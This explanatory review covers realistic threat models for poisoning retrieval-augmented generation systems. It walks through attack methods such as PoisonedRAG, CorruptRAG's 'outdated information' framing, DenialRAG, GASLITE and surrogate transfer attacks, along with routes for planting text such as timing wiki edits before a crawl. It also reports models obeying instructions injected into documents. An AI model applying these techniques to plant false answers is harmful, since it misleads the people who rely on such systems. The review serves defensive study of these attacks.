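# Realistic threat models for attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

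## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how planted text changes its answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches for that question. On its own, a language model has only its training data, which stops at some date and has gaps that the model sometimes fills with invented facts. RAG gives the model current text, which the operator can update without retraining the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-known attack on such systems, lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the services that use RAG.

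Retrieval-augmented generation is inherently vulnerable because much of the text it retrieves comes from sources the operator does not control, such as Wikipedia, news sites, customer uploads or a company wiki with many editors. Anyone who can write to one of those sources may be able to get text into the model's prompt. A document that an attacker plants or edits to change the system's answers is called a poisoned document.

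### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts. The corpus is the collection of documents, the retriever picks the few that seem most relevant to a question, and the generator is the language model that writes the answer.

Before the system takes any questions, software cuts long documents in the corpus into short passages, or chunks. For one test, Zou and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into separate 100-word texts, which gave 21,015,324 chunks. Each chunk is then treated as a document. This also matters to an attacker, because a cut can split planted text. *Confundo* (2026), a paper on poisoning under practical conditions, points out that real systems do not index documents verbatim and that earlier tests of attacks leave this out.

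Next, a neural network known as an encoder turns every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (usually several hundred of them) that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a vector as well, and the retriever compares it with the vector of each document. A common measure is the dot product:

score(q, d) = f(q) · g(d) = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + … + fₙgₙ

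Here f(q) is the vector of the question q and g(d) is the vector of the document d. Some retrievers use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The retriever sorts the documents by score and returns the k highest-scoring ones, called the top-k.

In a simplified example where vectors have only two numbers, the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a chunk about OpenAI's leadership has (0.8, 0.6), so the chunk's score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A chunk about Apple's leadership with the vector (1.0, 0.0) scores 0.60. If the six best chunks in the corpus score 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.77, and k = 5, only the first five go to the generator.

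The generator receives the question, the five documents and a fixed instruction from the operator. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the instruction was to answer briefly from the given contexts and to say it did not know if the answer was not there. No step checks whether a document is true. The score measures how close a document is in meaning to the question, so a false statement about OpenAI's chief executive scores as high as a true one.

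### The two conditions for a poisoned document

An attacker who wants the system to answer a target question with the name of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, must meet two conditions. The retriever must return the planted document for that question (the retrieval condition), and the document must change the answer when the generator reads it (the generation condition).

A planted document meets the first condition if it outscores the fifth-best honest document. In the example, that document scores 0.80, so a planted document that scores 0.98 replaces it, and the generator receives one false document and four honest ones. If the attacker plants five documents that all score above 0.96, the generator receives no honest ones. The score to beat depends on the corpus and may be low on a subject that the corpus hardly covers.

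The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a document that contains only the question gives the generator no answer to repeat. Zou and colleagues tested this by planting the question alone, text giving the attacker's answer alone, and both together. They planted five documents per target question in the corpora of three standard question sets, Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. In the table, "retrieved" is the share of the top five results that were planted documents, and "answers changed" is the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer.

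| Planted text | NQ: retrieved / answers changed | HotpotQA: retrieved / answers changed | MS-MARCO: retrieved / answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False passage only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Both joined | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

Planted text containing only the question always reached the generator but almost never changed the answer. On HotpotQA, the false passage didn't need the question attached to be retrieved, because a passage about the right people and places was already similar enough to the question. On the other two collections, the false passage alone filled fewer than half of the retrieval slots but still changed most of the answers.

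### PoisonedRAG, the baseline attack

In PoisonedRAG, each poisoned document begins with text designed to get it retrieved, followed by a short false passage written by a language model. The attacker chooses the target question and the wrong answer, and can add a few documents to the corpus but cannot read the corpus or query the generator.

The attack has two versions. A black-box attacker cannot access the retriever's internals and uses the target question as the retrieval part, a technique called query inclusion. A white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters and searches for a string of words that brings the document's vector as close as possible to the question's.

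Zou and colleagues tested 100 short factual questions from each collection, with five poisoned documents per question, k = 5 and eight language models. The black-box attack made the models give the chosen wrong answer to 88% to 99% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection, even though the corpora held between 2.7 and 8.8 million clean documents. On the Wikipedia corpus of 21 million chunks, the rates were 94% to 100%. Access to the retriever helped little. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the white-box and black-box attacks both reached 97% on NQ, and the white-box attack did slightly worse on HotpotQA (94% against 99%).

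In the black-box version of the attack, the system retrieved a poisoned document for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the 1,000 answers changed. An operator who tests a poisoned system with ordinary questions would therefore probably see nothing wrong. The four simple countermeasures in the paper (rewording the question, retrieving more documents, testing for unnatural text and removing duplicates) did not stop the attack.

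Five poisoned documents give the attacker a generous advantage when the system retrieves only five. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), breaks down the results by how many of the five were poisoned. The black-box attack on NQ succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned document, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five. One false document among four clean ones was therefore enough about half the time, but the famous success rates of over 90% apply when the generator is given little besides the attacker's text.

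These figures come from PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, which newer generations have since replaced. Later work finds that the weakness persists but is much more uneven. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks that each plant only one document, on eight models from four vendors. The ranking of the attacks changed from model to model, and none was the strongest on every model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4. That test had only 15 scenarios, so the two rates represent 7 and 14 successes, and models with closer scores could easily change order in a larger test.

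How well an attack works depends on the kind of system as well as the model. *Architecture Matters* (2026) criticises the literature for testing only systems that simply retrieve text and then answer. This criticism mostly applies to PoisonedRAG, but Zou and colleagues did test the black-box attack on one agent, a model that searches in several steps before it answers. The attack's success rates fell to 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO in that test.

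The attack remains important because researchers still test defenses against it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defenses and could verify that 8 of them used poisoned documents containing the target question, which PoisonedRAG's own code inserts.

### What attackers want, and what a threat model states

A chosen wrong answer is only one possible goal. In their survey of the field, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, sort attacks by whether they damage accuracy, fairness or privacy. In more practical terms, an outside attacker may want any of the following:

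- A chosen wrong answer, where the system states a particular falsehood in reply to a particular question.
- A slanted opinion, where the system leans towards one side of a dispute, one product or a prejudice about a group of people.
- Refusal to answer, also known as jamming, where planted text leads the generator to decline a question that it could have answered.
- Injected instructions, where the planted document contains a command and the generator obeys it instead of treating it as material to read.
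- Extraction of private text, where the attacker plants nothing and asks questions that lead the system to reveal what is in its corpus.

There is substantial evidence that injected instructions can change a system's answers. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a test on 11 models and 11 datasets that used one planted document to try to make the system answer "Yes" to every question. The success rate was often close to 100%. The models were open and modest in size (up to 32 billion parameters), and the instruction-tuned ones were generally more vulnerable.

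Whether planted text endangers a given system depends on who the attacker is. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and what the defender controls. Tran and colleagues examine each of the system's three parts in turn. A typical attacker can insert documents into the corpus but cannot read or delete other documents. The attacker may have black-box or white-box access to the retriever, and separately to the generator.

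DenialRAG describes one of the clearer threat models. The attacker wants the system to give a particular wrong answer to one question. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer but nothing about the retriever, the generator, the rest of the corpus or other people's questions. The attacker can insert exactly one document of at most 100 words and cannot query the system. The defender controls the retriever, the generator and its instructions, but not everything that enters the corpus, and does not know which document, if any, is poisoned.

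Zhurekbay and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know which defense is running. Unlike the corpus and the users' questions, which are private to one installation, most defenses come from published papers that anyone can read. Kumar and Sahaym instead assume an attacker who knows the filter's algorithm and thresholds.

### How studies measure attacks and filters

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions that get the attacker's chosen answer. Most studies count a success automatically when that answer appears anywhere in the reply. Zou and colleagues compared this method with reading the replies themselves and found modest differences. For GPT-4 on NQ, for example, the ASR was 97% by the automatic count and 92% by the human count.

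Counting every reply that contains the target answer can considerably overstate the attack success rate (ASR). If the target answer is Tim Cook, a reply saying that one source names him but appears to be wrong still counts as a success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested PoisonedRAG texts on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one poisoned document per question and Llama-3-8B as the generator. The target answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model, acting as judge, found that 35 of the 100 replies endorsed it and was uncertain about 9. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* is stricter in another way, counting a success only if the system did not already give the target answer from the clean corpus.

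Filters need their own metrics. A filter typically gives each document a suspicion score and blocks any document whose score reaches a threshold. As an example with invented scores, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and four target questions retrieve ten documents in total, four of them poisoned, one for each question.

| Document | In truth | Suspicion score | Filter's decision | Changes the answer if admitted |
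|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poisoned | 0.92 | Blocks | Yes |
| B | Poisoned | 0.85 | Blocks | Yes |
| C | Clean | 0.71 | Blocks | – |
| D | Poisoned | 0.64 | Blocks | No |
| E | Clean | 0.48 | Admits | – |
| F | Poisoned | 0.41 | Admits | Yes |
| G | Clean | 0.33 | Admits | – |
| H | Clean | 0.27 | Admits | – |
| I | Clean | 0.15 | Admits | – |
| J | Clean | 0.08 | Admits | – |

The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the filter admits. It admits one of the four, F, so the miss rate is 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that the filter blocks. It blocks one of the six, C, so the false-positive rate is about 17%. Even a 1% false-positive rate would remove about 26,800 clean documents if a filter screened the whole NQ corpus of 2,681,468 documents.

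Without the filter, A, B and F would change the answers to their questions and D would not, so the ASR would be 75%. With the filter, only F gets through, so the ASR is 25%. The miss rate is also 25%, but this is a coincidence. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.75, D also gets through and the miss rate doubles to 50%, but the ASR stays at 25% because D fails the generation condition.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the filter gives a random poisoned document a higher score than a random clean one, so it does not depend on the threshold. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document. A and B outrank all six clean documents, D outranks five and F outranks four, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

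A deployed filter needs a threshold. The threshold, together with the miss rate and false-positive rate it produces, is the filter's operating point, which AUROC does not measure. If an attacker rewrote the poisoned documents and some change in the system halved all ten scores at the same time, the documents would keep the same order and the AUROC would still be 0.875. But the highest score would now be 0.46, below the threshold, so the filter would block nothing. The miss rate would be 100% and the ASR would return to 75%.

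Kumar and Sahaym found a similar case in their experiments. A filter they had trained caught every poisoned document in a medical corpus until they padded those documents with shuffled words to match the length of the clean ones. The filter's AUROC was still high, at 0.953, but at the threshold in use it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. With a new threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32.1%. This was one filter of their own design on one corpus, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other filters.

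## What an outside attacker knows

The operator of a RAG system can keep five facts about it private: the exact wording of users' questions, the contents of the corpus, the retriever's weights (the numbers its encoder learned in training), the choice of generator, and the system prompt (the fixed instruction the generator receives with every question). The defense is not on this list because it is usually public. Only someone who works on the system could carry out an attack that requires all five facts, but if an attack requires none of them, it could come from anyone able to edit a web page the system reads.

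Four kinds of people might attack such a system. A stranger has never used it and sees only what is public. An ordinary user can also ask questions and read the replies. A contractor, such as a consultant who installed the search software, has seen some of the settings or logs. An insider runs the system and can look up all five facts. Strangers and ordinary users are outside attackers. A contractor whose access has ended is a borderline case, because they may remember which models the company chose.

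### The five private facts

Outsiders cannot read other people's questions, but they can predict many of them. For example, they can guess that customers will ask a shop's chatbot about refunds. Insiders, and contractors who maintain the logs, can read the exact wording. PoisonedRAG and the attack in Qian's *SilentRetrieval* (2026) both require the exact question.

Anyone can read a corpus that comes from Wikipedia or the public web, although a stranger may not know which pages the operator chose. An ordinary user learns more, because many systems show the sources of their answers. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes an attack that uses these sources to choose which outside sites to poison, and reports that online tests confirmed it was feasible against real systems. Only insiders and some contractors can read a company's internal documents.

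Some attacks depend on reading the corpus. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), the attacker finds an existing document that ranks too low to reach the generator and edits it until the system retrieves it. SilentRetrieval builds each poisoned document from the passage that ranks first for the target question. An attacker who cannot read the corpus has no such starting text and does not know what score a planted document must beat.

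The retriever's weights are often public. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open source, and that one small public encoder, MiniLM-L6, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. An outside attacker still has to find out which encoder a system uses. Technical documentation or the default settings of open-source software may reveal it. The weights of a commercial encoder stay with its vendor, and if a company has trained an encoder further on its own data, only its insiders have the new weights.

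Companies often announce which language model they use, so an outsider may know the generator. This knowledge seems to help an attacker little. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built PoisonArena, a benchmark for attackers who compete over the same question. They also tested each attack alone, with five poisoned documents per question and k = 5. For attacks that need access to the generator, they prepared the text on an open model such as Llama-3-8B and then used it against GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

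The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which needs no access to the generator, had success rates of 63% to 92% on these five models. AdvDecoding, which uses a language model's internals to write its text, reached 57% to 87%, compared with 49% on Llama-3-8B, so changing the model did not weaken it. ContentPoison, which queries a language model repeatedly while it adjusts the text, reached 36% on Llama-3-8B and 10% to 28% on the other models, but Chen and colleagues ran it on only 20 questions because it was so slow.

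Insiders and some contractors know the system prompt, and an ordinary user can sometimes persuade a model to repeat it. None of the attacks in this section needs it, so there is no direct measurement of what an attacker loses without it. Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that an unfamiliar prompt can either help or hinder an attacker. They added InstructRAG, a defense that uses instructions and worked examples in the prompt to make the generator assess each document. The success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG rose from 74% to 87%, while ContentPoison's fell from 36% to 18%.

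| Private fact | Who could know it | How an outsider could infer it | Attacks that need it | What the attacker loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Insiders and contractors with access to logs; users know only their own | Guessing common questions | PoisonedRAG, SilentRetrieval, *The Silent Saboteur* | Little if the attacker knows the meaning, much more if only the topic |
| Corpus contents | Anyone, if the sources are public; otherwise insiders and some contractors | Reading the sources shown with answers | SilentRetrieval, *The Silent Saboteur* | A starting text and the score to beat |
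| Retriever weights | Anyone, if the encoder is public; otherwise insiders or the vendor | Documentation and software defaults | White-box PoisonedRAG, GASLITE, SilentRetrieval | About 20 percentage points of retrieval in one test |
| Generator | Often anyone | Company announcements | AdvDecoding (internals), ContentPoison (repeated queries) | Usually little |
| System prompt | Insiders and some contractors | Persuading the model to repeat it | None of these | Unknown |

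### How published work classifies knowledge

Most papers describe attackers as black-box or white-box, but they use the terms differently. The black-box attacker in *PoisonedRAG* has no contact with the system and could be a stranger. In *The Silent Saboteur* and *RIPRAG* (2025), the attacker also cannot see the system's internals but can query it and use the replies to improve the planted text. This attacker needs at least an ordinary user's access, and must wait for the system to index each new version of the document before testing it.

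Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks that use one retriever to prepare text for another. *RIPRAG* classifies an earlier attack as essentially white-box because it uses the internals of an open-source retriever to choose its words. Qian classifies a similar method as black-box with limited access because the attacker never sees the internals of the target retriever.

PoisonArena has a more detailed scheme, which rates the practicality of an attack on seven dimensions. Three of them cover access to the generator, the retriever and the corpus. The other four are the attack's performance, its computing cost, how similar the poisoned documents are to each other, and their perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text, which tends to be high for unnatural writing). For the three kinds of access, a higher score means that the attack needs less:

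| Access to | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | None | Repeated queries | Internals, such as parameters |
| Retriever | Queries only | No such score | Weights, internal scores or direct control |
| Corpus | None | Part, such as titles or rankings | All documents |

The scores rank levels of access but do not measure how much harder each is to obtain. An attacker who queries the generator 10 times gets the same 0.5 as one who queries it 10,000 times. The scheme also does not score whether the attacker knows the question. By these definitions, black-box PoisonedRAG would get the top score for all three kinds of access, even though it requires the exact question. Chen and colleagues address that assumption in a separate experiment.

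*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on questions that the attacker knows beforehand from attacks on unknown future questions. In the survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers fall into the second group, compared with only 2 of the 56 defense papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers. Six of the 31 attacks extract unknown text from the corpus instead of planting anything, so the number of poisoning attacks on unknown questions is smaller. Experts chose 132 of the survey's 135 papers from 552 eligible ones, so the shares may be different in the literature as a whole, but the gap between attacks and defenses is wide.

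Some benchmarks classify attacks only by their goal, such as a chosen wrong answer or a refusal, so a defender cannot tell from the category who could carry out an attack.

### Attacks on an unknown retriever

An attacker who does not know which retriever a system uses can prepare the poisoned document on a surrogate encoder, a public embedding model that takes the place of the unknown one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. In outline, it has four steps:

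1. The surrogate turns the target question into a vector.
2. The attacker drafts a document and changes some of its words to bring its vector closer to the question's, according to the surrogate.
3. The attacker plants the finished text in the corpus.
4. The system's own encoder turns that text into a new vector, and the retriever ranks it against the other documents.

The surrogate encoder's vectors are not comparable with the target encoder's and may have a different number of dimensions, so only the text carries over from one to the other. The attack can still work because both encoders learned to place a question close to text that answers it, so a document that is clearly about the question tends to score well with either. Changes that exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate may have no effect on the target encoder.

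Qian tested this with Contriever, a public encoder from Meta, as the surrogate. The experiment used 3,452 NQ questions, a corpus of 361,000 passages, and one poisoned document per question. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The first row below is the white-box result, where the system under attack also used Contriever.

| Retriever under attack | Planted document in the top ten | Answers changed |
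|---|---|---|
| Contriever (white-box) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five unknown retrievers | 64.7% | 39.3% |

When the attacker didn't know the retriever, retrieval fell by about 20 percentage points and attack success by 18. Some of that drop may have come from differences between the retrievers rather than from the missing knowledge. Ben-Tov and Sharif found Contriever unusually easy to attack, and the other five retrievers may be harder to attack even for someone who has their weights. Qian reports no white-box results for those five.

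The attack's adjustments to the text seem to carry over to other retrievers. In a separate test on Contriever, documents that contained the false claim but had not been adjusted reached the top ten for only 38.2% of the questions. The adjusted documents did better than that on all five unknown retrievers. The comparison is rough, because Qian did not test unadjusted documents on those five.

The attacker in these results lacks one of the private facts but has two others, the exact question and the top-ranked passage from the corpus. A stranger might be able to get both for a system that searches Wikipedia, but not for one that searches a company's contracts. The corpus was also small. When Qian enlarged it to 21 million passages and tested a sample of 1,500 questions, the white-box attack's retrieval rate fell to 74.2% and its success rate to 41.5%. Qian did not test transfer at that size.

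### Attackers who know only the topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif studied the opposite case, where the attacker has the retriever's weights but may not know the question. Their attack, GASLITE, adds a string of chosen words to a passage containing the attacker's message. The attacker cannot read the corpus.

The attack relies on a simple property of the dot product. Suppose the attacker has m sample questions, q₁ to qₘ, and wants a passage p with a high average score across all of them. Using the notation of the previous section:

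average score = (1/m) × [f(q₁) · g(p) + … + f(qₘ) · g(p)] = [(f(q₁) + … + f(qₘ)) / m] · g(p)

The attacker therefore only needs to bring the passage's vector close to the average vector of the questions. This works best when the questions are similar. Suppose two questions about Harry Potter have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.7), and a passage with the vector (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.99 on both. If two unrelated questions have the vectors (1.0, 0.0) and (0.0, 1.0), the same passage scores only 0.71 on each, and a legitimate document about either subject could easily outscore it. An attacker who can plant several passages sorts the sample questions into groups of similar questions and writes one passage for each group.

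Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three levels of knowledge on nine retrievers, using the MS-MARCO corpus of 8.8 million passages:

| What the attacker knows about the questions | Passages planted | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with some sample questions | 10 | More than 50% on six of the nine |
| A broad sample of questions on all subjects | 100 | 5% to 20% on most retrievers |

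When the attacker knew the exact question, the planted passage always ranked first. The second level covered eight topics, with passages prepared using half of the questions on each topic and tested on the other half. An attacker with no real questions can use invented ones. At the third level, the attacker had about 25,000 sample questions, and a single planted passage never reached the top ten for any of the roughly 7,000 other questions tested.

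The attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. On Contriever, one passage reached the top ten for every test question on a topic. Contriever is common in earlier research, so a study that uses no other retriever may exaggerate what an attacker can do against other retrievers. Newer encoders were also vulnerable. Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine, and Stella was slightly more resistant.

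These percentages cover only the retrieval condition, and a passage ranked sixth to tenth would not reach a generator that takes only five documents. The attacker also has the retriever's weights, which an outsider can get only if the system uses a public encoder and the outsider knows which one.

### Knowing the question in advance

The assumption that the attacker knows the question has drawn the most criticism. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that this assumption makes many attacks unrealistic. According to its abstract, attackers who depend on a particular question would have to watch conversations as they happen, then write a poisoned document and plant it in time to affect the answer. An operator could prevent this by freezing the corpus or imposing a delay.

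This objection is sound for questions an outsider couldn't predict, but weaker for common ones. An attacker can plant a document about OpenAI's chief executive weeks before anyone asks, and a freeze keeps that document out only if it begins before the attacker plants it.

The attacker does not need the exact wording of a question either. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write ten paraphrases of each question in their NQ test, gave the attacker five of them and tested the system on the other five. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 74% with the original question. The white-box version rose from 84% to 87%, while GASLITE fell from 87% to 81% and AdvDecoding from 49% to 42%. The attacker still knew exactly what users wanted to find out, and planted enough documents to fill all five retrieval slots. The wording might matter more with fewer documents.

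The DirtyRAG abstract also argues that the text of existing attacks is so unnatural that a simple perplexity filter can reach an AUROC of at least 0.9 in detecting it. It adds that poisoned documents may fail to produce the answer the attacker wants even when the system retrieves them.

The AUROC figure, the only number in the abstract, has little to do with whether the attacker knows the question, because an attack can depend on a known question without producing strange text. SilentRetrieval requires the exact question, but its documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of clean text. In Qian's test, a perplexity filter caught only 8.7% of them.

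DirtyRAG is an alternative attack that works without knowing the question or having access to the system's internals. A language model writes the poisoned documents, and the attacker can prompt it to include any message. The abstract describes the attack as robust against standard defenses and introduces a benchmark, RAGAttack Bench, for testing under realistic conditions. It offers good reasons to test attacks that don't rely on knowing the question, but it gives no success rate for DirtyRAG.

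In *Someone Hid It*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly object that existing attacks on retrievers based on language models assume a known question and rely heavily on access to the retriever. They propose an attack that needs neither. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) also target unknown questions. Their method generates questions that different kinds of users might ask and uses feedback from surrogate models to improve the planted text.

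How realistic a question-blind attack is depends on how much the attacker can guess about users' questions. An attacker who expects users to ask who runs OpenAI lacks only the exact wording, which made little difference in the paraphrase test. One who knows only that users will ask about OpenAI has to cover many possible questions, and one who doesn't know the subject has a much harder task. GASLITE had little success with questions on all subjects, even with 100 passages and access to the retriever's weights. An outsider may be able to predict thousands of questions that people ask a public search engine, but not the name of a confidential project that employees ask about every day.

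## What an outside attacker can plant, and how much of it survives

An attacker who has guessed the question still has to get a document into the corpus. *PoisonedRAG* lists four ways: editing Wikipedia pages, publishing fake news, hosting a website for a crawler to find, and, in a company, having an insider add documents to the private collection. Zhurekbay and colleagues also list files that users upload and material that a company imports from third parties. Support tickets are another route if the operator lets the system search them, since any customer can open one.

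| Way in | Who can write there | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A new web page | Anyone | The crawler has to find the page, and better pages on the subject may outrank it |
| A public wiki or forum | Anyone, or anyone with an account | Moderators may remove the text before the system copies it |
| An uploaded file | Users of the service | The operator may use a file only for the user who uploaded it |
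| A support ticket | Customers | Staff may review or rewrite tickets before the system indexes them |
| A shared drive or company wiki | Employees and some contractors | Permissions, and an edit history that shows who wrote what |

The timing of an edit can matter as much as how quickly moderators remove it. Suppose a wiki's editors remove a false sentence within an hour, and a RAG system copies the wiki once a month. The sentence reaches the corpus only if the copy falls within that hour, but it then stays there for a month. An attacker who knows the schedule can make the edit just before the copy. *PoisonedRAG* cites a conservative estimate, from earlier research on poisoning training data, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

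Researchers testing poisoning attacks usually skip moderation and add the planted documents directly to the corpus. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the chance of success once the text is in the corpus. If moderators stop 80% of attempts and the attack works 90% of the time after that, a single attempt succeeds 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). An attacker with ten accounts can try ten times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one document gets past the moderators is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In practice, moderators who catch the first few attempts will probably look out for more.

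### Share of the corpus and share of the top-k

A poisoned document's influence depends on its share of the top-k, which can be large even when its share of the corpus is tiny. If an attacker adds n documents to a corpus of D clean ones, and r of them reach the top-k, the two shares are:

share of the corpus = n / (D + n)

share of the top-k = r / k

The table shows both shares for the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, with five planted documents per target question and k = 5. The last row uses the NQ questions.

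| Corpus | Clean texts | Planted share of the corpus, per question | Planted share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 1 in 536,000 | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1 in 1.05 million | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 1 in 1.77 million | 89% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 21,015,324 | 1 in 4.2 million | 95% |

On NQ, the planted documents' share of the top five was about 500,000 times their share of the corpus, because the retriever ranks documents instead of drawing them at random. Adding a million articles about football would not change the results for a question about OpenAI's chief executive, but five legitimate documents that scored higher than the planted ones would keep them all out of the top five.

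A larger corpus therefore helps protect against planted text only if it adds documents that compete closely with that text for retrieval. The Wikipedia corpus was almost eight times the size of the NQ corpus, but the share of planted texts in the top five results barely changed. However, the retrieval rate for Qian's attack, which plants one document per question, fell by about 10 percentage points in a much larger corpus.

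Even without an attack, the top five retrieved documents may include few that give the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check the top five for 50 NQ questions in a clean system. For most questions, fewer than three were relevant. A single planted document may therefore compete with only one or two that contradict it. Defenses that take a vote among the retrieved documents depend on how many contradict the planted ones.

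### One-document attacks

PoisonedRAG plants several documents that repeat the same false claim. Zhang and colleagues argue that planting enough documents to outnumber the honest ones takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one document per question.

CorruptRAG presents the false claim as a correction of outdated information. The planted document starts with the target question so that the retriever returns it. It then mentions the correct answer, says the sources for it are outdated, and gives the attacker's answer as the current one. The generator may therefore discount genuine documents retrieved alongside it. The attacker has to know the correct answer but needs no access to the corpus, the retriever or the generator.

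One version of CorruptRAG fills in a template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result as a more natural passage, which is meant to affect related questions as well. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, using Contriever as the retriever, k = 5 and four GPT models as generators (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo). The attack success rate (ASR) was between 84% and 98%, compared with 52% to 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document. With either attack, the retriever returned the planted document for at least 97% of the questions, so CorruptRAG's advantage came from its effect on the generator.

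DenialRAG plants a short passage, placed after the target question, that names the correct answer, calls it a misconception and invents a reason why earlier sources got it wrong. Other attacks tend to avoid mentioning the correct answer, in case it leads the model to answer correctly from its training. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that openly denying the answer worked better. Without the denial, using only the false claim, the average attack success rate on four models dropped by about 20 percentage points on NQ (from 79% to 58.5%), 13 on HotpotQA and 18 on MS-MARCO.

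They also compared DenialRAG with earlier one-document attacks, using eight models. Each cell gives the ASR on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with 100 questions per collection. The CorruptRAG results are for its rewritten version.

| Generator | PoisonedRAG, one document | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 / 73 / 61% | 77 / 85 / 70% | 89 / 94 / 86% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56 / 55 / 47% | 66 / 74 / 75% | 88 / 89 / 80% |
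| GPT-4o-mini | 49 / 65 / 40% | 79 / 87 / 74% | 84 / 87 / 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 / 55 / 37% | 83 / 82 / 66% | 79 / 75 / 67% |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25% | 44 / 57 / 36% | 55 / 61 / 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40% | 82 / 91 / 80% | 69 / 77 / 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30% | 76 / 91 / 69% | 44 / 44 / 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35% | 60 / 49 / 46% | 60 / 49 / 48% |

DenialRAG averaged 83.5% on the four cheaper models (the first four rows) but about 53% on the other four. CorruptRAG's average fell less, from 76.5% to about 65%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat denial against its own knowledge, but cannot easily tell whether a fact has changed since its training. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a model's own knowledge would offer little protection when it answers questions about a company's internal documents, which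 the model has never seen.

The two papers report very different success rates for CorruptRAG. On GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues found rates of 85%, 89% and 88% for the rewritten version, compared with 44%, 57% and 36% in the table. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, while Zhang and colleagues chose theirs at random, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Even if the system would have got 30 of the 100 NQ questions wrong anyway, and the attack had succeeded on all 30, the attack would still have succeeded on 55 of the other 70, or 79%. Differences in the planted passages, the prompts or the version of GPT-4o may account for the rest.

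Both papers also count an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears in the reply. This may inflate the figures for these attacks especially, because a document that discusses two competing answers may lead a careful model to mention both.

### Retrieving more documents

One defense against planted text is to increase k, the number of documents retrieved, so that the generator receives more legitimate documents. If an attacker plants five documents and k = 50, they make up at most 10% of the documents the generator receives. Raising k above the number of planted documents made the attack in *PoisonedRAG* less effective but did not stop it completely.

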